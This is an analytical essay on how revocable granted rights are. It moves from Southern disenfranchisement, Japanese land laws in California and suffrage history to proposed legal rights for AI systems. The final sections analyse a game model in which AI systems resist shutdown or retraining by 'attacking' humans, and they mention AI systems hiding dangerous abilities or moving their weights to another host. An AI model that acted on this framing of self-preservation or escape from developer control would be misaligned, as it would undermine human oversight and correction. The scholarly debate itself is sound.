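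Where the law did not protect Black workers, some employers offered protection. Naidu cites the economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, who found that landowners kept workers by shielding them from violence and from other white people instead of paying higher wages. The less safe Black people were, the more this protection was worth, so landowners profited from the insecurity. Their representatives in Congress later weakened federal welfare programmes that would have made workers less dependent on landowners.

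Even so, employers never managed to stop Black workers from moving. Each landowner wanted the others to respect his contracts, but he also wanted to hire their workers at harvest time. Moving was the one way workers could bargain without the help of the law, and in the 1910s hundreds of thousands of Black Southerners left for the North.

### Black farm owners after 1890

Black land ownership grew while the Southern states were taking away the vote. The federal census counted about 120,000 Black farm owners in 1890, 188,000 in 1900 and 219,000 in 1910. The number was about the same in 1920 and fell in the following decade, when low cotton prices and an insect pest, the boll weevil, ruined many farmers of both races.

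The number of Black farm owners grew, but so did the number of Black tenants, so in both 1900 and 1910 only about a quarter of Black farmers owned at least some of the land they worked. Among white Southern farmers the share was about six in ten. Cotton prices had risen since the late 1890s, which helped tenants save for a farm.

Political power during Reconstruction still affected who owned land after Black Southerners lost the vote. World Policy Conference's *Political and socioeconomic effects of Reconstruction in the American South*, a summary of research by Frieden and colleagues, reports that in 1900 and 1910 Black residents were more likely to own homes and farms in counties where the federal government had been stronger during Reconstruction. Frieden and colleagues trace this mainly to education, since Black officeholders had raised taxes for schools and people kept what they had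 learned after losing the vote.

Black landowners were able to keep their property for several reasons that did not depend on voting. White owners sold them the land, often poor or remote plots that few white buyers wanted, and white merchants and banks lent them money against it. A rule that made Black titles doubtful would have reduced the value of those sales and loans. White owners also relied on the same deeds, registries and courts.

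In *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), the Supreme Court, which had refused to help Black voters in 1903, unanimously struck down a Louisville, Kentucky, ordinance that barred Black people from moving into a house on a mostly white block. Charles Buchanan, who was white, had sued to enforce the sale of a plot to William Warley, who led the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The two had arranged the sale to test the law. The Court ruled that the ordinance interfered with an owner's right to sell his property. White owners then excluded Black buyers by private agreements among themselves, which courts enforced until 1948.

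Poorer white farmers often saw Black landowners and tenants as rivals. In southwestern Mississippi, armed bands called whitecaps drove Black farmers off the land in the early 1890s and again after 1902. Local merchants and large landowners, who stood to lose tenants and debtors, pushed for prosecutions. This gave Black farmers some protection, but it depended on white people whose interests could change.

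### Japanese farmers in California

Japanese immigrants in California had never been able to vote, even after farming there for decades, because federal law allowed only white people and people of African descent to become naturalised citizens. At first they could buy and lease land like anyone else.

In 1913 California barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland and limited their leases to three years. The law did not name the Japanese, but everyone knew it was aimed at them. The Japanese government protested, and President Woodrow Wilson sent his secretary of state to Sacramento to argue against the bill, but the legislature passed it. It left alone the property rights that a 1911 treaty guaranteed to Japanese subjects, such as the right to own a house or shop.

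The 1913 law was easy to avoid. Japanese immigrants put land in the names of their American-born children, who were citizens, or bought it through companies. In 1920 California's voters approved a stricter law by about three to one. It ended farm leases, banned share purchases in companies that owned farmland and tried to stop parents from acting as guardians of land held by their children. The Supreme Court upheld the main restrictions in 1923. The land that Japanese immigrants farmed shrank by about a third between 1920 and 1925, though falling crop prices probably contributed. California's supreme court struck the law down in 1952, the same year Congress allowed Japanese immigrants to become citizens.

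Some white Californians profited from Japanese farmers. Large landowners leased to them because they paid high rents, and after 1920 some owners made informal deals to get around the law. But white farmers who competed with the Japanese had more votes, and politicians won support by attacking immigrants. The landowners' profits did not save the leases, which suggests that profit protects a right only when the people who profit also control the decision.

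This comparison also suggests that citizenship gave people some protection even without the vote. A Southern legislature could not openly forbid Black citizens to own land, because the Fourteenth Amendment and a federal law of 1866 prohibited it. California could forbid Japanese immigrants to own land because the courts accepted eligibility for citizenship as a ground for treating people differently. Southern states had evaded a similar prohibition on racial voting rules, but their legislators had a much stronger motive to restrict voting than landownership, because Black voters could remove them from office.

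### When the vote came back

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 helped reverse Southern disenfranchisement by suspending literacy tests in seven of the eleven former Confederate states. The other four had no such tests. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) used this difference to test whether Black communities received more public money once their residents could vote.

The study combined three comparisons: before and after 1965, between states with and without literacy tests, and between counties with larger and smaller Black populations. The county comparison was useful because the tests had mainly excluded Black people, so ending them should have changed the electorate most where many Black people lived. In the states that had used the tests, each additional ten percentage points in a county's Black population share brought roughly 5 percent more state money per resident over the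 next fifteen years. The average county in those states gained 12.4 percent. The Washington Informer reports a larger figure from a later version of the study, 16.4 percent over twenty years.

Nearly three-quarters of this state money was for education, and more Black teenagers enrolled in school in the same counties. Few Black politicians sat in Southern legislatures in these years, so most of the change must have come from white politicians who now wanted Black votes. George Wallace promised permanent segregation when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, but at his 1971 inauguration he said that the state "belongs to us all".

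The result held when Cascio and Washington accounted for court-ordered school desegregation, Black activism and redistricting, which might have raised spending in the states with literacy tests anyway. Before 1965, the relationship between a county's Black population and its state funding had also followed similar trends in states with and without the tests.

Aneja and Avenancio-Leon compared wages in pairs of neighbouring counties, only one of which the Voting Rights Act had placed under federal supervision. Between 1950 and 1980, the wage gap between Black and white men narrowed by about 5.5 percentage points more in the supervised counties, mostly because Black men's wages rose.

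Government jobs are part of the explanation. Black workers in the supervised counties became 2 to 4 percent more likely than white workers to get one, and these jobs paid them about 20 percent more than private ones. Private employers who competed with the government for workers then had to raise their pay. Congress had also banned job discrimination in 1964, but that law applied in unsupervised counties too. It may have worked better where Black voters could press officials to enforce it, and that improvement would be part of the effect of the vote.

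White landowners and employers had no reason to provide most of these gains. They would pay for some schooling to keep workers, and they would let a Black farmer keep land he had bought from them. But they gained nothing from giving Black workers well-paid government jobs or a fair share of the state budget, so those came only when politicians needed Black votes. Land ownership also fits this account. The number of Black farmers kept falling after 1965 because machines, debt and large farms were driving out small farmers, and the vote did little to protect them.

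Weaker protection for voting may already be affecting pay. In *Disenfranchisement and Economic Inequality*, Aneja and Avenancio-León (2019) found that racial inequality in both public and private wages grew after the Supreme Court ended preclearance in practice in 2013. This early evidence covers only a few years, and the turnout studies disagree about how much Black voters lost in that time. Legislatures and employers may have become less responsive to Black voters before any large drop in voting appeared.

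## Whether the record is a fair test of the theory

France, Prussia, Mississippi and the Cape attract attention because people lost the vote there. Places where everyone kept it attract less, so a list of famous losses cannot show how likely a loss is. Estimating that likelihood would require counting all the grants of the vote and how many of them a later government cut back.

### No clean count of reversals

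Nobody seems to have published such a count for the whole world. Przeworski came close to having the data for one. *Conquered or Granted?* tests explanations of suffrage extension on records that go back to the first representative institutions, but in a footnote Przeworski sets contractions aside "for the lack of space". He writes that they are interesting but would need a different theory and a different arrangement of the data. He also leaves out the United States, because the states set their own voting rules.

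In his paper on secret voting, Przeworski counts a few contractions of the suffrage in passing. Countries switched between public and secret voting 48 times. The suffrage widened on 13 of those occasions and narrowed on four, two of them in Guatemala. His count includes only cuts that coincided with a change in the ballot, so it leaves out Peru's literacy rule of 1895, which left voting public.

One could try to extract a count from the dataset *Political Institutions and Political Events* (Przeworski and colleagues, 2013), known as PIPE. It grades each country's male franchise in each year from 0 to 7, where 2 means that only property owners vote, 5 covers literacy tests and 7 means nearly all men vote. A fall from one year to the next looks like a reversal, but the coding rules make it hard to interpret:

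- A country scores 0 when its government suspends the suffrage law, so a coup can register as a much larger cut than a law that disenfranchises millions.
- The score is missing where provinces or states set the rules, which removes the United States, Mexico, and South Africa before 1968. The Southern and Cape reversals therefore do not appear at all.
- The grades follow the wording of the law. Brazil's law of 1881 kept the old income threshold, so only its literacy rule could lower the score, although the register shrank by almost 90 percent.

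The other main source is the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, whose historical series Our World in Data (2025) publishes. It estimates the share of adults with the legal right to vote, ignoring limits based on age, residence or criminal conviction. France's 1850 law worked through a residence rule, so it would not lower the French score. The series also ignores exclusion in practice. According to Our World in Data, the score stays the same when a country stops holding elections, unless a new law explicitly changes the suffrage. Chile's 1973 coup would therefore count as a loss of the franchise in PIPE but not in V-Dem. Prussia's three classes would lower neither score, since every man kept a vote.

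It is also unclear which grants such a count should include. Przeworski's paper on secret voting lists the first electoral rules of 181 countries, counting a few twice because they lost and regained independence. In 116 of them, the first rules gave the vote to all men or all adults. Most of these countries adopted their rules after the First World War, and they had no propertied electorate that could later concede the vote to the poor. Rulers who feared voters in that period often left the franchise alone and banned the opposition, using the one-party system that Przeworski calls Lenin's "innovation". Finding few franchise cuts in the twentieth century would therefore be weak evidence that the vote binds anyone.

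For the United States, at least, there is a list of groups that lost the vote. Bateman's *Disenfranchising Democracy* quotes Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book on "a gradual movement toward democracy with no reverses" as an example of how people misremember American history. Free Black men lost the vote in several states before the Civil War, and many immigrants who were not citizens lost it in the early twentieth century. Women lost it in New Jersey in 1807 and in Utah in 1887.

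### Votes that outsiders imposed

The South may be the wrong place to test the theory. Congress imposed Black suffrage on planters who had promised nothing, so its later loss may reveal little about whether elites are bound when they grant the vote themselves.

Imposed grants are common. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, found that a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in 28 percent of the countries that have it. Dharmapala argues that extensions across racial lines have mostly come from above, from a government in London or Washington that local white settlers could not easily capture. Racial restrictions spread when the settlers took control. He estimates that ten years after independence, the probability of a formal racial restriction was about 0.6 higher than it would otherwise have been. The average across the dataset is 0.33. The estimate is smaller but still significant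 when he drops places that were already independent when their records begin. He concludes that class and race restrictions ended for very different reasons, which groups the South with the colonies rather than with Britain and France.

This is a good objection to using the South to explain why elites grant the vote, but a weaker one to using it to test whether they can take the vote back. The coup condition compares the taxes the rich would save with the cost of the attempt, regardless of how the voters got the vote. A landowner who pays the same tax has the same reason to want it cancelled either way.

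How people got the vote may still affect how hard it is to take away. A crowd that frightened a government into conceding the vote has shown that it can organise, while people who owe the vote to an army may never have tested their own strength. Imposed votes should then be easier to take back, and the South would make conceded votes look more fragile than they are. But several conceded votes were taken back faster than those in the South.

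| Place | How men got a wide vote | First law that cut it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | King conceded it after a rising, March 1848 | Three classes, May 1849 | 14 months |
| France | New government decreed it after a revolution, early 1848 | Residence rule, May 1850 | Just over 2 years |
| Russia | Tsar conceded an elected assembly, 1905 | New electoral law, 1907 | About 2 years |
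| Hungary | Allies required it, November 1919 | Bethlen's decree, early 1922 | Just over 2 years |
| American South | Congress imposed it, March 1867 | Poll taxes in Georgia and Virginia, 1877 | 10 years |

The Southern vote lasted longest, probably because the federal constitution protected it and a national party still wanted it. France is an imperfect example of a concession, because the crowd had already overthrown the king, and the men who widened the franchise owed their positions to the crowd. Prussia is a better example, because the king who conceded the vote stayed on his throne.

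All five places are in the table because the vote failed there. A fairer comparison would follow every extension of the vote that a government made under threat. Aidt and Jensen's study of European countries between 1820 and 1938 is a starting point. It uses revolutionary events abroad to measure how threatened a government was likely to feel. One more such event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men with the vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. The study stops at the reform. To test the claim that the vote is harder to take back, the next step would be to compare how long these reforms lasted with how long the tax and wage concessions of the same years lasted.

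Even this comparison would miss the places where the vote protects people best, because a ruler who expects disenfranchisement to fail does not attempt it, and historians have no attempt to record.

### Why Britain did not go back

*Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) puts the share of adult men who could vote in Britain at 11.8 percent before the reform of 1832 and 17.4 percent after it. The reform of 1867 raised it to 33 percent and that of 1884 to about 55 percent, and in 1918 all men got the vote. No later Parliament narrowed the electorate in general. The exception came in Ireland in 1829, just before the first of these reforms, when Parliament let Catholics sit as members and at the same time raised the property requirement for Irish county voters, which took the vote from most small freeholders. In *Democratic Exclusion*, Bateman (2013) argues that politicians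 in Britain, France and the United States often extended and restricted the vote together in this way.

British Conservatives wanted a smaller electorate. Basu and colleagues used 300 parliamentary votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each member wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s to the 1910s, the Conservatives' preferred share was more than 50 percentage points below that of comparable Liberals. But Conservatives governed for long periods in those years and either left the electorate alone or, in 1867, enlarged it.

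Elites may have had little to gain from narrowing the suffrage. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, saw no sign of a large transfer from the elite to the newly enfranchised in England. Przeworski quotes them in *Political Rights, Property Rights, and Economic Development* and offers a model that may explain this. In the model, voters tax everyone at one rate and share the proceeds only among themselves. Suppose seven people earn 10, 7, 5, 3, 3, 0 and 0, the voter with the middle income chooses the tax, and high taxes waste some of the money.

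| Who votes | Tax rate | Combined income of the top three after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | 50% | 23.3 |
| Top five | 21% | 20.7 |
| All seven | 50% | 16.3 |

The rates are Przeworski's, and the last column follows from his formula. The top three earned 22 between them, so at first they gain slightly at everyone else's expense. Letting in two more voters costs them 2.6, and letting in the last two costs them another 4.4. Britain's nineteenth-century reforms belong to the stage where the cost to top earners was still low, because nearly half of men and all women still had no vote in national elections after 1884.

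This explanation helps the theory account for the absence of reversals, but if the reforms redistributed so little money, it is hard to see why a crowd would have accepted them in place of a revolution.

Landowners also had the House of Lords, which could block any bill until 1911. In 1909 it rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes, and after two general elections Parliament reduced the Lords' veto to a power of delay. If landowners had tolerated a wide franchise because of the Lords, they should have turned against it after 1911. Instead, Parliament gave the vote to all men in 1918. Basu and colleagues attribute the change in Conservative opinion mainly to the First World War, which arguably made it harder to exclude men.

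Inequality is a better candidate explanation. Whatever their party, MPs for highly unequal constituencies preferred a male franchise 10 to 20 percentage points smaller than MPs for highly equal ones did. Declining inequality therefore made a wide franchise easier to accept, as the theory predicts. The Conservatives could also win under the new rules, and they held office for most of the twenty years after 1886.

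Basu and colleagues conclude that politicians widened the vote only when they stood to lose more by excluding people than by including them. If that is right, Britain's record is less reassuring than it looks, because few politicians later want to take back a vote granted on those terms. Its survival is weak evidence that it would have held against a Parliament that did want to take it back.

### Parties that extend and defend the vote

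Other scholars explain the extension of the vote without any promise to the poor. Lizzeri and Persico start from early nineteenth-century Britain, where patronage absorbed public money that fast-growing cities needed for other things. Politicians can buy the support of a small electorate with favours, but a large one is cheaper to please with public services. Part of the elite would therefore want a wider vote for its own benefit. Basu and colleagues disagree, and think the wider vote came first and led to the spending on public services.

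On Lizzeri and Persico's account, an elite has no reason to regret extending the vote unless public services become less valuable to it or the larger electorate's votes can also be bought. The latter seems to have happened in Brazil, where the cost of controlled votes led politicians to cut the electorate.

A second group of accounts is about winning elections. Teele found that in the 44 percent of countries where women got the vote gradually, after some men had it, politicians supported reform when they faced competition and expected women to favour their party. Valelly, in *How Suffrage Politics Made—and Makes—America* (2018), describes a decades-long struggle between Southern parties over "a free ballot and a fair count", which ended when the Democrats forced Black voters out of competitive politics.

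In Bateman's account, coalitions extend the vote to some people and take it away from others in order to stay in power. The American conventions and legislatures that abolished property requirements tended to restrict Black men's voting rights at the same time, and the same people supported both changes most strongly. Dharmapala, however, found no evidence across 131 jurisdictions that abolishing property requirements made racial restrictions more likely. The link may be specific to American coalitions, and Bateman says that different choices could have produced different patterns.

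The threat of revolt is the better-supported explanation of why poor men got the vote. Aidt and Jensen's results support it, and *Conquered or Granted?* concludes that the poorer classes fought their way into politics, while parties used women's suffrage to compete with each other. Germany is a harder case. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to show that a strong workers' movement delayed the vote, but Germany had a broad male franchise from unification, and Przeworski complains that they have to dismiss this franchise with "ad hoc arguments that it was ineffective".

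On how people lose the vote, the two accounts predict different things.

| Question | Commitment theory | Party competition |
|---|---|---|
| When does the attack come? | When the threat behind the vote has faded, or in a recession | When a party controls the law and fears losing office to these voters |
| Who loses the vote? | The poor, who vote for taxes | The other side's supporters |
| Who gets it back for them? | The excluded, by threatening revolt | Politicians who want their votes |

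The timing of disenfranchisement in Prussia in 1849 and Hungary in 1922 fits the explanation based on fear of taxes. Saxony in 1896, North Carolina in 1900 and the Cape in 1951 fit party competition better, since each attack followed opposition gains or a close election and none depended on a recession. The choice of whom to disenfranchise also favours party competition. South Africa exempted white men from the property test in 1931, which makes little sense for a ruling group worried only about taxes, because poor white voters would have been as much of a threat to it.

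The evidence on who restored the vote supports the same conclusion. Louis-Napoleon in 1851 and the American Congress in 1965 both expected to gain from the voters they brought back, though protesters also put pressure on Congress. In Saxony workers demonstrated, but the law restricting the vote changed only after the parties that had passed it fell out with each other.

The two accounts overlap, because Acemoglu and Robinson count investment in parties among the things that make the vote costly to remove. They differ when a party no longer needs the voters it once organised. Those voters should remain protected if the investment protects them, but not if their protection depends on the party's need for their votes. The Republicans' neglect of Southern voting rights after 1896 points to electoral need, because Black Republicans in the South still had party organisations and, in North Carolina,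 held office.

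## How revocable legal rights for AI systems would be

No jurisdiction has yet taken a legal right away from an AI system, because none appears to have granted one. The nearest cases are mostly symbolic. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never made clear what rights this gave the robot. In 2021 South Africa's patent office accepted an AI system as the inventor on a patent, though the patent belongs to the system's human owner. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but rejected the idea in 2020.

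Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, as people and companies do. Idaho barred it in 2022 for AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, partly in response to campaigners who wanted rights for the Great Salt Lake. Legislators proposed similar bans in Ohio and Missouri in 2025 and in Oklahoma in 2026. The Ohio bill would also stop an AI system from owning property, running a company or marrying.

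These bans are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal them as easily as a grant of rights. But they already limit the effect of a grant in another state, since a system with rights there might have none in Utah.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under American law a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. It is doubtful that this would work for long, because many states dissolve a company that has no members. Even if it did, the rights would belong to the company rather than the program.

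### Why trade might protect a right

The most developed proposal for granting AI systems rights is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a Virginia Law Review article by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems that can plan as well as humans, and that pursue some goals their makers did not intend, should have private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Their aim is to protect people, and the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

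Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, which may copy, alter, restrict or delete it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company has reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The original system can pursue its goals only if it avoids being replaced. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and they count shutdown and retraining as human attacks.

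| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. The figures are illustrative and apply to systems of moderate power, since a weak system could not threaten anyone and an overwhelmingly strong one would have nothing to fear.

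Protective rights, such as a right not to be switched off or given new goals, could improve this outcome. Humans could still make the system work for them, but they would have to treat it better. In one example, the system gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it rebels, while humans get 3,500 if it obeys and 3,000 if they leave it alone. But if a successful attack brings humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of these rights works. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, which would leave them with less than 3,000.

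Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would keep such a promise. They concede that "rights, once granted, can be abandoned", and a right not to be switched off works against human interests whenever it matters. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), a shorter version for a general audience, they trace the problem to the fact that any gain to the system is an equal loss to humans. Richard II's promises to the rebels of 1381 had the same problem.

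They think private-law rights would last because both sides profit from trade. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce that sale. A promise not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, and the two can keep trading. After 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought.

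In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked whether reputation could get people to keep their agreements with AI systems without any change in the law, since people mostly buy from firms that want to keep their customers. Salib agreed that reputation is much of the reason people keep agreements in an ordinary economy. But he thinks that it builds on law, and that communities that manage without law tend to be small and close-knit. If a developer emptied its AI system's digital wallet today, the law would treat the money as the developer's own.

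The evidence that trade keeps the peace comes from relations between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research linking a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities to less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern violence and voting, and do not show that a group's trading partners will defend its legal rights. White landowners in the American South profited from Black workers for decades while taking away their vote.

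### What discounting does to the numbers

The total of 5,001 is based on valuing a trade in the distant future the same as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote and say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only above a certain threshold.

Suppose that each side values the next round at *d* times the present one. Trade that goes on forever is then worth

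3 / (1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. At 0.9995 the trades are worth 6,000 in all, and it takes 3,583 of them to pass 5,000. At 0.9993 they are worth about 4,286, and no number of extra trades is enough.

How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade.

| One trade every | Lowest value of next year relative to this year | Equivalent yearly interest rate |
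|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.80 | 24% |
| Week | 0.97 | 3.2% |
| Month | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| Year | 0.9994 | 0.06% |

Most governments and companies could meet the daily condition, but none could meet the yearly one. The outcome depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with what one side could seize. A side that values next year's trade at 0.95 of this year's would need trade worth 250 a year to forgo seizing 5,000. Nobody knows what that ratio would be between people and AI systems.

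The trade might also end. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once people have nothing to sell, but they think this may take a long time, because a highly capable system could still gain by leaving some work to people. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI system that was short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers for the same reason. If it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better without them. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year that trade would become worthless, the side that valued next year at 0.95 would need trade worth 725 a year instead of 250.

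The model also makes peace look safer than it is by assuming that a player who attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it earned from trade beforehand. The article's appendix has a three-round version in which each trade brings 4 and a successful attack brings 10, so three trades bring 12 and beat an attack. But an attacker would normally keep its earlier earnings, so one that traded twice and attacked in the third round would have 18. Salib and Goldstein say that the peaceful outcome requires a game with no known last round. Even then, each side has to compare an attack with the trade still to come, so the first 1,667 trades don't deter an attack once they are over.

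Humans also gain more from an attack if the AI system saves. Suppose that *d* is 0.9995, so that humans always expect another 6,000 from trade, and that an attack would bring them 5,000 plus the system's savings. If the system saved all of its 3 per trade, attacking would become the better choice after 334 trades, which is less than a year at one trade a day. Humans would gain less by attacking a system that spent its earnings on computing time as it went along.

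### Taking a share instead of attacking

Besides trading honestly or launching an all-out attack, a legislature could tax each trade so that 2 of the AI system's 3 went to people. The system would still gain 1, so it would still have a reason to trade, and people would get 5. The gains from trade therefore give people a reason to keep trade going but not to leave the system its full share. Heavy taxes would also weaken the system's reasons for keeping the peace. If it gained only 1 from each trade, it would keep the peace only if it valued each round at more than 0.9998 of the one before.

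Salib and Goldstein recognise that governments might tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights would mean little, and that political rights could guard against this. They reply that few governments tax foreign companies or resident non-citizens that heavily, even though these groups often cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trade. But foreign companies can take their business elsewhere, and both groups may have a government at home that will complain. An AI system that ran only on its developer's computers would have neither protection. California ended Japanese farmers' leases even though the tenancies were profitable and the farmers had a foreign government on their side.

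Companies have sometimes lost everything this way. Between 2004 and 2007 the Russian government used tax claims to break up Yukos, the country's largest oil company. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights awarded Yukos's former shareholders almost €1.9 billion, which Russia did not pay.

Salib and Goldstein give another example in a footnote on why AI systems would need to be able to sue. Portugal's Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. The merchants were valuable to the kingdom, and foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants. Church officials continued because they kept the money while the whole country bore the loss.

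A developer that regained ownership of its AI system would keep everything the system earned, while everyone who hoped to trade with AI would suffer from the loss of trust. This is a difficulty for a model that treats all humans as one player. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about shutdown, where the company gets the benefit and the rest of humanity shares the danger.

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, explains the security of property differently. In an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he asks why the other 49 American states do not amend the Constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. He answers that everyone else would fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that might take human property. He expects them to hold back because weaker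 systems will know that they too will become obsolete, so people could keep their property even after they had nothing left to sell.

Filan objected that the stronger systems could treat those that still did useful work differently from those that did not. Assadi replied that any system might one day stop doing useful work. His reply is weaker when humans take property from AI systems, because no human voter will ever become an AI system. Similarly, white voters in the Cape let Parliament remove Coloured voters from the common roll without much fear for their own votes. People who had lent money to AI systems or invested alongside them would have the most reason to worry.

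### Repeal and the American Constitution

If Congress or a state granted AI systems private-law rights by statute, a later majority could repeal the statute. Courts would then have to decide how much the systems could keep of what they had acquired.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. That clause does not mention persons, so an AI system that had lawfully bought shares could argue that the government owed it payment for seizing them. But a law that ended the system's personhood would also end its ability to sue or to hold the money. The Constitution's due process guarantee covers only a "person". The Supreme Court treats companies as persons for many purposes, and in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), a case about a religious freedom statute, it explained that the purpose is to protect the human beings behind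 them. An AI system that owned itself would have no such people behind it.

A legislature could avoid the question of whether it had taken property by letting AI systems keep what they owned and barring new purchases, as California first did with Japanese farmers in 1913. It could also use taxes, which courts seldom treat as a taking.

The Contract Clause bars states, but not Congress, from impairing contractual obligations. It protects only existing contracts, so a state could still stop AI systems from making new ones. Courts also allow some interference with existing contracts when the public need is serious. In 1934, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave homeowners more time to pay their mortgages during the Depression.

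The closest precedent is the corporate charter, by which a government creates an artificial holder of rights. The British Crown chartered Dartmouth College in 1769. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature tried to turn the college into a public university under trustees it could influence. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) the Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract, which the state could not alter without the college's consent.

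This protection was weaker than it looked, because a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one, as Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion. States began to write such reservations into charters, general company laws and their own constitutions. A company formed under those laws accepts from the start that the legislature may change the terms.

The reserved power has a limit that helps shareholders. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1881), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a Boston freight railway's charter, but held that repeal did not destroy the property and contracts the company had already acquired, which its shareholders and creditors could still claim. If a legislature ended the personhood of an AI system that owned itself, creditors could collect their debts, but there would be no shareholders to receive the rest. That money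 might go to the state, or to the developer, who would own the system again.

Safety concerns would give a legislature still more room to revoke AI systems' rights. In 1867 Mississippi sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, and soon afterwards a new state constitution banned lotteries. The company argued that the ban violated its contract, but in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court upheld the ban because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A legislature that feared AI systems could make a much stronger case for revoking their rights than Mississippi could for banning lotteries.

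Nobody has tested these doctrines on an AI system, and a court might extend them. But under present law, the Constitution would probably protect the people who had dealt with an AI system better than it would protect the system itself.

### Neutral rules, courts and developers

A government could also leave the rights in law but make them hard to use, as Southern states did with the vote. Banks must check the identity of their customers, and Salib told Filan that a bank probably cannot legally open an account for an AI system. A law could give AI systems the right to own money without changing the banking rules. Legislators could also require a human signature on large contracts, or liability insurance that no insurer would sell to an AI system.

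Each of these rules would have a respectable purpose, such as preventing fraud or money laundering. A judge could not easily tell whether legislators had adopted a rule for that purpose or to make the right useless, and some legislators would doubtless have both aims.

Judges might also read a grant narrowly. Someone who regretted a deal with an AI system could argue that the developer was the real party to it, or that the system had exceeded its authority. Salib and Goldstein expect judges to follow written law, so they think the law has to change before courts will enforce such contracts. Courts might then handle simple disputes well. For example, a court can order a company to hand over computing time it sold, and the company can comply quickly. Supervising how a developer treats its own system would be much harder, and American courts refused a comparable task when Jackson Giles asked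 for help with Alabama's registrars in 1903.

Developers could take most of the benefit of these rights without any change in the law. An AI system needs computers to run on, and the company that made it may be the only one with both the computers and a copy of the system. Suppose the system earned $3 from each trade and its developer charged $2.90 for the computing time. The system could still own property and make contracts, but almost everything it earned would go to its former owner.

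Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be free to contract with any willing party, which should let them find a cheaper host. But a system can use that freedom only if it can take its weights with it. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the system behaves, and developers guard them as trade secrets. Black farm workers in the South could at least move to another county, though employers lobbied for laws to stop them.

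The secret ballot protected Chile's farm workers from their landlords, but Salib and Goldstein oppose a general right to privacy for AI systems because a system might use it to hide dangerous abilities. They may be right about the danger, though without privacy a system could not hide from its developer that it was looking for another host.

### Changing the holder

Unlike the officials and landlords who disenfranchised voters, an AI developer can change what the rights holder wants, by retraining the system.

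A developer could train an AI system to waive its claims, sell its work cheaply or hand over its earnings. No one would have broken a contract, and the system would still own its property. The online essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which supports rights for AI systems, suggests that the rights would cost little if systems already shared human goals, because they could donate their income to the people they agreed with. A court could not easily tell whether a system making such a donation had always shared its developer's goals or had been trained to adopt them the week before.

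If a company wrongfully deleted an AI system, there might be no one left to bring a claim. Salib and Goldstein note the same problem when they explain why humans and AI systems could not usefully promise not to destroy each other. If someone wrongfully kills a person, relatives can sue, and Yukos's shareholders won their award years after the company had ceased to exist. An AI system has no relatives or shareholders, so no one could sue for it unless a law appointed someone to do so.

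Salib and Goldstein rely on the right to sue for harm to deter people from deliberately destroying AI systems, and they say it covers much of the same ground as the protective rights they reject. This creates a tension in their argument, because they do not expect humans to honour a right against shutdown or retraining if it is granted alone, but they need a very similar right to make contracts worth having. They answer that the profits of trade would make the whole package of rights worth honouring.

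The profits from trade would deter a developer from deleting an AI system only if deletion ended the trade. In their model, the two sides never deal with each other again after an attack. But a developer that deletes an AI system can train another and trade with it instead. The developer loses income during the training and has to pay for it, and it may get a system that suits it better. The model's choice between 5,000 for an attack and an endless series of 3s for continued trade is therefore not the one a developer would usually face.

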